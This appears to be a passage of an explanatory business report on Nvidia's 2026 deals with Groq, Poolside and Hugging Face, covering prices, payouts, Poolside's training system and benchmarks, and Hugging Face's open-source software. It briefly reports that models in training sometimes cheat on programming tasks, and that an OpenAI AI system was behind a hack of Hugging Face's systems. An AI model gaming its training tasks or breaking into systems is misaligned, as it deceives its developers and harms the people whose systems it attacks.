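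That should be around the end of 2026, when Axios's sources expected the final payout to shareholders. In November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, and at that rate the sum is less than one day's revenue.

### What investors and employees received

Groq's shareholders received money for their shares and also kept them. According to Axios, most were due to receive per-share payments based on the $20 billion valuation, with about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year.

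This schedule does not match Nvidia's payments to Groq. Nvidia paid about 76% of its $17 billion at closing and about 18% in mid-2026. Paying out 85% of even that smaller total at once would have required $14.5 billion, but Groq had received only about $13 billion. Groq may have used some of its own cash, or the percentages Axios heard may have been approximate.

Employees' terms depended on whether they moved to Nvidia and how many of their shares had vested. Startup employees earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and usually get none until they have worked a full year.

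| Group | Vested shares | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff joining Nvidia, about 90% of the workforce | Cash | Nvidia stock in place of unvested shares, earned over time |
| About 50 people among those joining Nvidia | Cash | Cash for their unvested shares too, with no further wait |
| Staff staying at Groq | Payment for their shares | A package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company |
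| Anyone with less than a year at Groq, whether staying or leaving | Some money up front | No need to complete the first year |

Nvidia had a good reason to replace unvested Groq shares with its own stock instead of cash, because engineers who leave early lose part of it. The staff who stayed at Groq took a bigger risk. Nvidia shares can be sold once they vest, but a stake in what remains of Groq pays off only if the company succeeds without most of its engineers, and even then perhaps only after a sale or public listing.

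Groq had never organised a sale in which employees or investors could cash in their shares, so the Nvidia deal was probably the first chance many employees had to get money for theirs.

Axios summed up the result as "Everyone gets paid." On these terms, the Groq deal was much more generous to ordinary employees than licence-and-hire deals in which only a few leaders moved. But former Groq engineers have sued the board over the deal.

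In September 2025, investors put $750 million into Groq at a valuation of $6.9 billion. Three months later, at the $20 billion valuation, each share brought in about 2.9 times what they had paid. If they all received the standard payment, their $750 million became about $2.2 billion, and they still owned their part of Groq. Groq had raised about $3.3 billion in total, less than a fifth of what Nvidia agreed to pay.

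Nvidia's price was less extravagant than it looks next to $6.9 billion. Groq's prospects had improved during the autumn, and Reuters reported that investors were willing to value it at about $14 billion before Nvidia made its deal. The $17 billion in the accounts is about 21% more, a fairly ordinary premium for a takeover. However, the investors would have been buying a stake in the whole of Groq, while Nvidia didn't acquire the cloud business or ownership of the technology.

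### Groq since the deal

Groq now sells computing power instead of designing chips to compete with Nvidia's. It says it aims to become a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in AI. *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026) reports that co-founder Doug Wightman is now chief executive. Simon Edwards, the finance chief who took over when Ross left, no longer has that job. Davis, the investor who announced the $20 billion price, has become Groq's executive chairman.

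Groq's business depends on GroqCloud, which Nvidia did not take. By June 2026 the service had 5 million developers and processed trillions of tokens a week, according to CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026). It ran in 13 data centres with a combined capacity of 57 megawatts. *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Groq wants more than 200 megawatts in 2027.

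Some of that capacity will come from LPX racks that Groq is buying from Nvidia, its former competitor. Groq says its platform suits training as well as inference, and Deutscher expects the company to use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs for training.

To pay for the expansion, Groq raised $1 billion in two separate rounds in the summer of 2026. Davis's firm, Disruptive, and the hedge fund Infinitum led the first, which raised $650 million in June. Disruptive also led the second, announced on 17 August, which raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Groq called the August round a Series A, a name startups normally give to their first large round, although the company was already ten years old.

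The $3.5 billion valuation includes the new cash. Without it, investors valued Groq at $3.15 billion, which may still have included much of the $650 million from June. If Groq had spent none of the June money, they valued the rest of the company at about $2.5 billion, a substantial sum for a business that had just lost about 90% of its staff. But the lead investor's founder is also Groq's executive chairman, so the valuation is weaker evidence of Groq's worth than one set by an outsider.

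Reports differ on whether Nvidia had already joined the August round. Dina wrote that it had, but Deutscher reported that Groq had said only that Nvidia planned to join later, without naming an amount. PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026) also described Nvidia's participation as planned. Nvidia therefore probably had not yet invested when Groq announced the round. If it does invest, some of its money may come back to it when Groq buys more LPX racks.

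The $1 billion Groq has raised so far is unlikely to pay for growing from 57 to 200 megawatts. It works out to about $7 million for each of the 143 added megawatts, and a data centre filled with AI chips usually costs several times that. Groq will probably have to borrow, rent equipment or sell more shares.

By November, Davis was discussing another round with investors at a valuation of $8 billion before any new money, according to EconoTimes' *Groq Executive Chairman Pitches $8 Billion Pre-Money Series B Valuation* (2026), which attributed the news to Bloomberg. That valuation is more than twice August's and higher than the $6.9 billion of September 2025, when Groq still had its chip designers, but it is so far only an asking price. If outside investors agree to it, Groq's shareholders will have received billions of dollars from Nvidia and still own a company worth more than it was in September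 2025.

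## What did Nvidia get from Poolside, and why did it pay $6 billion?

Nvidia paid $6 billion for a licence to use the Model Factory, the software Poolside uses to build and test its AI models, and for the chance to hire nearly everyone who had built it. Nvidia wants both for its Nemotron models. A month before the deal, Poolside had released a model that beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at programming despite having about a fifth as many parameters. Nvidia's interest is therefore easy to understand, though the price is harder to explain.

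### The terms and the date

Besides paying for the non-exclusive licence and offering jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff, Nvidia is investing $1 billion in the company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. More than 100 of those offers went to engineers whom Nvidia wants to work on Nemotron, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn't Buy* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal's report on Poolside's letter to shareholders. The three founders are staying at Poolside. Eiso Kant and Jason Warner run the company together, and Margarida Garcia runs operations.

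Newcomer broke the news on Thursday 20 August 2026 by publishing the contents of the letter. Forkast gives that date and says Bloomberg and The Information later confirmed the story. PYMNTS gave the date as "Thursday (Aug. 21)", though 21 August was a Friday, and TNW wrote that the announcement came on Friday. Neither company had published the terms, so there was no real announcement on either day.

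The August reports give the same number of offers but not how many people accepted. Most of those who got offers probably accepted, since the alternative was to stay at a company that had stopped building frontier models and had not announced a new plan.

### How the Model Factory works

Kant said in a July 2026 Latent Space interview, *Inside the Model Factory*, that building models is "90% engineering". When Poolside started in 2023, AI developers were training models with loosely connected scripts. Poolside hired specialists in large computer systems to connect every step, from raw data to finished model, in one system. They judge the system by how long it takes to test a researcher's idea, get a trustworthy result, and build it into the next model. According to Poolside's *The Model Factory*, experiments that once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour.

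Poolside's system sends data to the machines while the model is training. Many developers instead fix the dataset in advance and copy it to every machine, so they must repeat the whole job to make a single correction. A Poolside service called Blender takes a set proportion from each source, such as 20% from one and 10% from another, and a researcher can test a different mixture by changing a few settings. Because the system never overwrites stored data, Poolside can trace any token back to when it entered training and to the version of the code then in use. Kant said the company could still repeat runs from two years earlier.

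Poolside trains its models with a program called Titan. Rowell and Kant explain in *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace* that a full-size run takes thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, so Poolside first trains thousands of small models. From these it estimates scaling laws, which predict how a larger version of the same design would perform. For example, to choose the batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, a researcher writes a short program listing the candidates, and the system schedules a run for each one and collects the scores. Poolside's engineers used to dread such experiments, but now they regularly run hundreds over a weekend.

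Large training runs often break down because a fault in one machine can halt thousands of others. The Model Factory tests the machines before a run begins. If one fails during the run, the Model Factory can handle the fault and restart training without waiting for an engineer.

The model then practises programming through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, and the system adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Poolside points out that code suits this method because a computer can check an answer by compiling the program and running tests. The company assembled 409,000 practice environments for its most recent model, according to its *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026). In about 38,000 of the tasks, the model has to reproduce changes that programmers made to some 17,000 software projects. In others it repairs bugs that Poolside inserted, or rewrites deleted files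 until the tests pass. Models sometimes learn to cheat on such tasks, so Poolside blocks part of their network access while they practise.

The system also evaluates each large model during training, sometimes every few hundred steps, so researchers find out early whether a change has worked. Kant estimates that 35 engineers and fewer than 70 researchers run 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, or at least 140 per researcher. AI agents do a growing share of the work, including writing code, launching jobs and evaluating results, while researchers still supply the ideas.

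Much of this is public. Titan builds on TorchTitan, an open-source project from the developers of the PyTorch software, and Poolside's *The hidden engineering behind foundation model building* introduces a series of posts on the main parts of the system. Nvidia could read the posts for free, but they do not include the code, which has grown to thousands of components, or the experience of the people who wrote it. Kant compared the Model Factory to Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer. He said that someone who had worked at Foxconn for a decade from the early days could rebuild it because they would have seen every decision, but that a visitor would have no chance. By that reasoning, the licence would be worth far less to Nvidia without the 109 people.

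### The Laguna models

Poolside used the Model Factory to build Laguna, a family of models that specialise in programming. All of them are mixture-of-experts models.

The first two models, Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1, came out on 28 April 2026. XS.2 has 33 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and runs on a single GPU. It solved 68.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing problems in real software, according to Doolpa's *Poolside Releases Laguna XS.2* (2026). M.1 has 225 billion parameters, with 23 billion active. Poolside kept M.1's weights private until June, when it made open weights its default, according to LabIndex.

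M.1 was a respectable model but not a leading one. TinAI lists it at 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, behind the 79.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size. M.1 trailed by more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, scoring 40.7% to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 56.9%.

Poolside narrowed the gap within three months. On 21 July it released Laguna S 2.1, 60 days after it started training the model on 4,096 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The table compares the model with other open-weight models, using scores Poolside published that day. SWE-Bench Multilingual covers several programming languages, and DeepSWE contains longer tasks that are hard to partially solve.

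| Model | Parameters (active) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Multilingual | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion (50 billion) | 88.3% | – | 69.0% |
| Tencent Hy3 | 295 billion (21 billion) | 71.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion (8 billion) | 70.2% | 78.5% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1,600 billion (49 billion) | 64.0% | 76.2% | 9.0% |
| Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | 63.8% | – | – |
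| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 56.4% | 67.7% | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 38.6% | – | – |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | 33 billion (3 billion) | 33.4% | – | 0.3% |

Laguna S 2.1 beat several models many times its size, though China's Kimi K3 was well ahead of it. In its press release, Poolside (2026) called it the West's most capable open-weight model. The scores support that claim for programming, at least against Nvidia's own models and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. They don't measure other kinds of work, and the model's Hugging Face page, Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1*, lists text as its only input and output.

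Laguna scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is almost the same size, scored 38.6%. The comparison must have been uncomfortable for Nvidia. Some of the gap exists because Poolside concentrates on programming, while Nvidia builds Nemotron for wider use. Poolside also ran Laguna in its own harness, the software through which a model uses tools, and it admits that Laguna sometimes struggles in other companies' harnesses. However, for most of the tests, Poolside used the highest score it could find for each rival.

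Laguna S 2.1 also needs extended reasoning to get its best scores. Without it, the model's DeepSWE score falls from 40.4% to 16.5%, though its Terminal-Bench score is 60.4%, still above Nemotron 3 Ultra's.

The improvement from one Laguna model to the next is better evidence for the Model Factory than any single score. Poolside trained Laguna XS 2.1 and Laguna S 2.1 on exactly the same data in the first stage. It attributes most of the difference between them to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and the rest to S 2.1's larger size, code fixes and small changes in method. Nvidia could apply those methods to Nemotron.

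### Why Poolside sold

Poolside needed more chips than it could pay for. In October 2025 it arranged to use more than 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs through the cloud company CoreWeave, starting that December, according to TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025). Rowell and Kant say Poolside's existing cluster had about 10,000 older-generation GPUs.

The founders told investors in their letter that they had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for the new cluster, which by then was due in January. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," they wrote. Poolside could not easily find a replacement because suppliers had already sold their GB300s through 2026 and well into 2027, TBPN Digest reported.

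Nvidia, whose products Poolside wanted to use, was one of the investors in that round. Dataconomy, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia planned to put in $500 million at first and up to $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest. Poolside already had commitments for more than half of the $2 billion, but too few other investors came forward in time.

After losing the cluster, Poolside kept training with the chips it had and released all of its Laguna models. In July it was still expanding. It had just started training a larger Laguna model, and Kant discussed hiring in the interview with Latent Space. But it no longer had a realistic chance of matching OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders wrote that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough for a model that rivalled the best, but that next year's leading models would need a cluster more than ten times larger. They blamed a shortage of data-centre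 space and contracted computing power as well as money.

Nobody can test the claim about what Poolside would have built. In July, Laguna S 2.1 trailed the best closed models, scoring 40.4% on DeepSWE against 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Poolside was improving quickly on a few thousand older chips, so the claim is not absurd. The founders' account of the money is more convincing, because a company that had struggled to raise $2 billion had little hope of paying for a cluster ten times the size.

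### Is it really not an acquihire?

The founders were right to tell investors that the deal was not an acquisition, because Poolside still owns its software and they still run the company. Their denial of an acquihire is much weaker, since Nvidia made offers to nearly all of the technical staff. In the founders' favour, Nvidia is also paying for a software licence. It could have tried to recruit the same engineers without paying Poolside, but they would have had to leave their code behind and write it again. The licence lets them keep working on the system they know.

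That makes the software valuable mainly when the people who wrote it are using it, which is Kant's own point about Foxconn. It is hard to believe that Nvidia would have paid anything near $6 billion for the code alone. So the deal is essentially an acquihire in which the team brings its tools, even though the founders stay behind.

### Why Nvidia paid so much

According to TNW, Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that it was not clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee. Speed is probably the biggest reason. Gear Live, relying on the Journal, says Nvidia wants to build one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, able to compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Poolside used to need six months for each model, but it released Laguna XS.2 five weeks after starting training and Laguna S 2.1 in under nine. Poolside took about three years to reach that pace, and Nvidia would rather not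 spend three years repeating the work. Nvidia also has access to far more chips than Poolside ever did, so Poolside's system should achieve more there.

However, speed alone does not justify an unlimited price. Poolside had raised a little over $500 million by April 2026, according to Doolpa. Unless it also had large unreported sources of money, it developed the Model Factory and the first Laguna models for a small fraction of $6 billion.

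Dividing the licence fee by the number of offers gives about $55 million per person. This is a poor measure of what Nvidia thinks an engineer is worth, because the fee also covers the software. If the software alone were worth $1 billion, the remainder would come to about $46 million per person. The fee goes to Poolside, and Nvidia has to pay the engineers' salaries and stock on top of it.

Nvidia may also have wanted to support a company it had backed. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* describes Nvidia as the investor behind most of a new group of AI labs. It supplied $800 million of the $2 billion that one of them, Reflection AI, raised in October 2025. Nvidia is now investing in Poolside the full $1 billion it conditionally promised in 2025, at the same valuation. Loyalty to an earlier commitment explains that investment well, but it does little to explain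 the other $6 billion, which Poolside plans to pass on to its investors. If Nvidia had mainly wanted to keep Poolside in business, it could have paid the whole $2 billion for the lost cluster and saved $5 billion.

Poolside's unchanged $12 billion valuation is odd, because in 2025 the company had a full technical team and 40,000 chips on the way. The new figure may include the $6 billion fee, which would value the rest of Poolside at about $6 billion. If it doesn't, Nvidia is paying last year's price for a company that is about to lose most of its engineers. Even $6 billion would be high compared with the $3.5 billion at which investors valued Groq in August, since Groq still had a working cloud service.

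The sellers' expectations probably pushed up the fee as well. Poolside's shareholders had recently been hoping for a $12 billion valuation and would have resisted a deal that took away the technical team for a few hundred million dollars. Nvidia had little reason to bargain hard, because $6 billion is less than nine days' profit at its rate in the quarter to October 2026.

Speed and the team together make the best case for the deal, but they fall well short of proving that it was worth $6 billion. The price was high for Poolside, though Nvidia could easily afford it. Nvidia won't know whether it overpaid until it releases models built with the licensed software.

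### Who receives the $6 billion, and how Nvidia accounts for it

The $6 billion is for Poolside's investors, not for the staff as a group, according to the letter reported by TNW and Gear Live. The letter is the best source available because Poolside decides how to distribute the money. Employees who own shares may receive part of it, but the amount would depend on the rights attached to their shares, since startup investors often hold a class of shares that gets paid first.

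Nvidia took part in an earlier $500 million funding round for Poolside, so as an existing investor it may get some of the fee back. If the shares it is buying now also qualify for the payout, Nvidia would recover roughly another $460 million, almost half of its new investment.

Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026, which covered the quarter to 25 October, were the first that could have included the deal. The summary figures do not show Poolside separately. However, operating expenses rose by only $0.8 billion from the previous quarter, to $9.2 billion, and the gross margin hardly moved, so Nvidia did not charge the $6 billion against that quarter's profit. It must have recorded the licence as an asset, unless the deal still had not closed by 25 October.

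Nvidia will probably treat the deal as the purchase of a business rather than an ordinary licence, as it did with Groq, because it is again getting both technology and an organised workforce.

On 26 July, before the deal, Nvidia had $21.1 billion of goodwill and $3.0 billion of other intangible assets, such as technology and licences. If it splits the fee as it did with Groq, it would add about $5.1 billion to goodwill and $0.9 billion to technology. If it treats the fee as payment for an ordinary licence, its other intangible assets would triple to about $9 billion, and it would have to deduct the whole $6 billion from its profits over the licence's useful life.

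### Nemotron before and after the deal

Nvidia was already a serious developer of open-weight models before its deal with Poolside. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, was larger than any model Poolside had released. In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition, in which it shares computing resources and expertise with companies such as Mistral, Thinking Machines and Perplexity. By August Nvidia had added Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and was working towards a trillion-parameter model, according to TNW.

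Nvidia's weakness was its models' performance relative to their number of parameters, at least in programming. The computation needed for each token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion and Laguna S 2.1 has 8 billion, so Ultra needs about seven times as much computation per token, yet it scores lower on the two tests in the table that both models took. This difference matters to a developer that wants companies to run its models on their own machines. Poolside says a customer can run Laguna S 2.1 on a single DGX Spark, a desktop computer that Nvidia sells.

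The licensed software includes practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which could improve Nemotron's programming, and a system for running experiments, which could help Nvidia's researchers test changes of any kind more quickly. Nvidia will still need time to build a trillion-parameter model with it. Poolside needed 60 days for a model with 8 billion active parameters, and its engineers also have to adapt their system to Nvidia's clusters and to the existing Nemotron team's methods. The large model was still in development when the deal became public, so it will be a better test of the licence than any model Nvidia had nearly finished before the engineers arrived.

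The project has also lost a powerful supporter in Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it made the deal and had argued publicly for open models. He resigned before the November results (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Colette Kress, the finance chief, is interim chief executive.

### Poolside since August 2026

Poolside keeps the Model Factory, the rights to its models and $1 billion of Nvidia's money, but it has few engineers left if most of the 109 accepted. According to Sacra, Poolside sells coding tools to organisations that want to run AI within their own systems, and its engineers work alongside those customers' teams. Maintaining the products will be difficult without the people who built them. Their departure also makes Poolside's right to license the Model Factory less valuable, because it would have few people to help another AI developer install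 the code.

In their letter to investors, the founders predicted that open models would make human-level AI a cheap commodity, so that software and accounting would earn low margins. They expect the money to be in problems, such as curing cancer, that no amount of intelligence can solve without real-world experiments. A company with that outlook might well sell its system for building coding models and try to use AI for scientific research instead. It would still need capable models, but it could use other developers' open ones.

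The Texas data centre is a separate venture. Poolside announced Horizon, a 2-gigawatt campus in west Texas, in October 2025. CoreWeave was to lease the first 250 megawatts for 15 years, with an option on another 500, according to Sacra. The plan later ran into difficulty, and Distill Intelligence's *Poolside announces deployment on Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA* lists a report that Poolside held talks with Google and other cloud providers to revive it.

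The infrastructure company that Poolside spun out is now building a smaller, 1.2-gigawatt version of the site. It appointed a chief executive about two months before the Nvidia deal and a finance chief in the same week, TNW reported, so it was preparing to operate on its own before the engineers received their offers. The site would still have about 20 times the capacity of Groq's whole cloud service in June.

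## Why is Nvidia buying Hugging Face outright, and what will it own?

Nvidia will own the Hub and the business that runs it, and will have the right to decide how the Hub works. It will also employ the people who maintain some of the most widely used free software in AI. Nvidia has not explained why it chose a purchase over a licence. The likely reason is that Hugging Face gives its main software away, so a licence would have added almost nothing to what Nvidia could already use.

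### The terms and the price

Under the terms Nvidia filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 3 September 2026, it would pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion, offer up to $1.0 billion in shares to retain staff, and complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Huang confirmed the retention plan in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026). If Nvidia treats those shares as it seems to have treated the stock for Groq's engineers, it will count them as pay and record a purchase price of about $11.9 billion.

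Hugging Face's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) is roughly $150 million, according to Estrada. The full $12.93 billion is about 86 times that figure, and the shareholders' part alone is about 79 times. Nvidia paid about six times yearly revenue for Mellanox. Hugging Face is growing. Its recurring revenue had just passed $100 million a year when Delangue gave an interview to the venture capital firm a16z, and the company has said it is close to making a profit. But its revenue would have to grow more than twelvefold to bring the price down to a multiple similar to Mellanox's.

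Most people use the Hub for free. The $150 million a year averages $750 for each of the 200,000 companies on the platform, and many presumably pay nothing. Nvidia is paying shareholders about $660 for each of the 18 million users.

The price makes more sense as a way to sell chips. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. At that margin, about $23 billion of extra sales would cover the full $12.93 billion price. Spread over five years, that is $4.7 billion a year, or 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. However, only sales that Nvidia would have missed without owning Hugging Face count, and it was profiting from open models before the deal. Nobody outside the company can measure those additional sales, and Nvidia may struggle to measure them too.

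Nvidia has a strong reason to look for new customers. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, estimates that seven companies supply about 70% of its revenue, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Several of the seven, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, are developing their own chips. Ellerbroek thinks Nvidia wants more competition among model developers and cloud companies because lower prices for their services would leave more of the money for chipmakers. Huang told CNBC that cloud providers make up half of Nvidia's business and open models largely drive the other half.

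### How the deal came about

A year earlier, in 2025, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion. The investment would have given Nvidia about 7% of the company and made it the largest minority shareholder. The founders wanted the platform to stay independent, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). Delangue did not confirm the offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

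Delangue says he approached Huang in the summer of 2026 because Hugging Face needed more money and scale to spread open models. He wants to reach 100 million users within a few years. Huang had recently signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, which Delangue took as a sign that the two companies wanted the same thing.

A security breach had also strengthened Delangue's belief in open models. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI system was behind a hack of Hugging Face's data-processing systems, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026). Delangue said his team had to defend itself with open models because closed ones would not do the job.

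The negotiations took a few weeks. The Information reported an agreed price of $12.9 billion on 26 August, a week before the companies signed. Huang said his first reaction when Delangue approached him was to wish Hugging Face would stay independent. But he said there were other bidders, and $12.9 billion was "what it took to close the deal". Neither man would name the other bidders, but Salesforce had reportedly tried to buy the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

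Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had not paid to keep Hugging Face out of other hands, and that the company was worth the price. But in the same interview he said he had wanted to make sure it ended up "in great hands", which is close to the motive he denied. Nvidia had good reason to care who bought Hugging Face, because a cloud company or a rival chipmaker could have used the Hub to favour its own products. Nvidia may also have wanted the business for itself.

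Delangue's decision to sell the whole company is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. He had reportedly refused to let Nvidia own 7% of it, and in the a16z interview he had argued that the industry's future depended on competition, not consolidation. His explanation is that "the planets aligned" over the summer. The price surely helped, since $11.9 billion is 70% more than the valuation he reportedly refused.

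### Who gets the money

Hugging Face last raised money in 2023, when Salesforce's investment arm led a $235 million round at a valuation of $4.5 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Those investors will get back about 2.6 times what they put in after three years, while the last investors in Groq before its deal got a slightly higher multiple in three months.

Nvidia will be paying three of its competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, because they invested in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, but the amounts are small. All the investors in that round together bought about 5% of the company. That stake is worth about $620 million at the sale price, or less if Hugging Face has issued more shares since. The three chipmakers share that sum with Salesforce, Google, Nvidia itself and others.

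The people who made the models on the Hub get nothing from the sale. Eric Hartford, who created an open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini it was unfortunate that Hugging Face had never found a way for creators to earn money from their work. He said he would have been rich if he had been paid a dollar per download.

### The Hub

The Hub works much like GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Each model has a page and an address that combines the publisher's name with the model's. The page has the weights, the settings needed to run them and usually a description of how the developers trained the model. A programmer puts the address into a line of code, and the software downloads the files and keeps a copy for next time.

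Those addresses help keep users on the Hub because they appear in many programs, tutorials and research papers, all of which someone would have to update if the models moved. The site also holds more than 500,000 datasets and a million applications, many of which depend on models stored there.

Hugging Face earns most of its revenue from cloud services for AI developers. Companies pay for private areas of the Hub, where they keep models, and for servers on which Hugging Face runs models for them. The Hub can also pass a user's request to an outside company, known as an inference provider, that runs the model. Groq and its rival Cerebras have both been providers.

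Nvidia will not own the models on the Hub. Alibaba, for example, keeps its rights in the Qwen models, and anyone who has downloaded a model may continue to use it under its creator's licence. Nvidia warned in its filing that governments might restrict open-source AI or models from China, according to The Energy Mag. Such limits could badly hurt the Hub, where one of the Qwen models became the most-liked in September, EconoTimes reported.

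### Transformers, llama.cpp and ggml

To run a model, a computer needs both the weights and code that describes the model's design, such as the number of layers and how each one processes the text. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains this code for hundreds of designs, so a programmer can often replace one model with another by changing only the address.

Other software for running models also relies on the definitions in Transformers, so a developer with a new design wants Transformers to support it on the day of release. Hugging Face's engineers decide what goes into the library, which Hartford calls "the gatekeeper for model releases".

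Llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers, including laptops with no Nvidia chip. The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote it in 2023 to run Meta's Llama model on a MacBook, and he and his team joined Hugging Face in early 2026. The program can use weights compressed to about four bits each. Gemma 4 31B, the model in Nvidia's test of the LPX, takes 62 GB in the usual 16-bit format but about 16 GB at four bits, so the compressed version fits in the memory of a good laptop.

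Llama.cpp relies on a smaller library, ggml, for the arithmetic, which has separate code for different kinds of hardware, including Intel and AMD processors, Apple's chips and several makers' GPUs. Nvidia will therefore employ the people who make it easier to run AI without Nvidia products. Nvidia's commercial interests differ from users' interests more here than in any other part of the purchase.

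### What others keep under an open-source licence

Nvidia cannot stop people from using the versions of this software that are already published, because their licences apply whoever owns Hugging Face. Hugging Face publishes Transformers under the Apache 2.0 licence, and llama.cpp and ggml use the MIT licence. Both licences allow anyone to use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also covers the contributors' patents, but a user who sues over patents in the software loses that patent licence.

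| | What it does | What Nvidia will control | What others keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub | Stores and distributes models, datasets and applications | The website, its rules, its user accounts and its customer contracts | Their own models and any files they have downloaded |
| Transformers | Supplies the code that defines each model's design | The official version and most of its maintainers' time | Every version published so far, to use or develop further |
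| llama.cpp and ggml | Run models on ordinary computers and many kinds of chip | The jobs of Gerganov and his team | Every version published so far, to use or develop further |

Nvidia could still put later versions under stricter terms, reject changes that help its rivals, or give the maintainers other work. Other developers could then copy the last free version and continue it under a new name, which programmers call a fork. When HashiCorp restricted the licence of Terraform, its tool for managing cloud systems, in 2023, other companies created a fork called OpenTofu within weeks.

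A fork of Transformers would be harder to maintain, because somebody would have to pay engineers to add each new model. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon could easily afford that together, so the threat of a fork should discourage Nvidia from restricting the software.

The licences offer much less protection for the Hub, because users cannot fork a website's accounts, reputation or customer contracts. A developer can move one model to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, in an afternoon, but moving 3 million models, along with their discussions and the links between them, would require thousands of publishers to act at about the same time.

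### Huang's promise to stay neutral

Nvidia made three commitments in its filing, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks them. Nvidia said that the platform will stay open, that people can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and that Hugging Face will continue to support other chipmakers' hardware. The filing does not include the best-known promise, that developers will not have to use Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it.

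Inside the Suits attributes the fourth promise to Huang's personal social-media account. But Huang also made it in the announcement on Nvidia's website, so the company would find it hard to disown. In the same announcement, he promised that developers would be free to choose their cloud and inference provider.

None of these statements gives AMD or developers who use its chips a contract to enforce. A company must describe its plans honestly in a securities filing, but it can generally change them later. The pledge would carry more legal weight if a regulator made it a condition of approving the deal.

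Nvidia and Hugging Face have repeated the commitments since September, though Nvidia cannot really keep or break its promises until it owns the company. In October, after reports that the US Justice Department was asking about the deal's effect on rivals, Nvidia said that Hugging Face would work with other cloud and chip companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). When Huang left Nvidia in November, Delangue reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang returned as chief executive on 1 December, and three days later EconoTimes reported that Delangue had given assurances that the plan was still on track.

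### What the promise leaves open

Hugging Face could support every chip and still favour Nvidia's. When a developer releases a new model, for example, Hugging Face could have a fast version ready for Nvidia's GPUs the same day and one for AMD's a month later. AMD's chips would be supported, as promised, but most users would already have chosen which chips to use.

Default settings raise a similar problem. Many people copy the sample code from a model's page and rent whatever hardware the site suggests. If the code and the suggestion both assume an Nvidia GPU, choosing anything else takes extra work. Such defaults are already common in AI, simply because most developers have Nvidia's chips.

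Search results matter because Nvidia has its own models on the Hub, more than 500 of them. Huang calls the company the site's largest contributor of open models and data, while Delangue made the narrower claim that it is the largest American contributor. Nvidia could rank its Nemotron models higher in the search results or advertise them on the front page without removing any competitor's models.

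Routing requests to inference providers involves money more directly. If a user doesn't pick a provider, the Hub assigns one by a rule that its owner sets. Nvidia has guaranteed computing deals for some of its customers, and Fortune suggested that Hugging Face could help it find users for the capacity those customers leave idle. If the rule sent requests to those customers' data centres, users would still be free to choose a provider, as Huang promised, but most would not do so.

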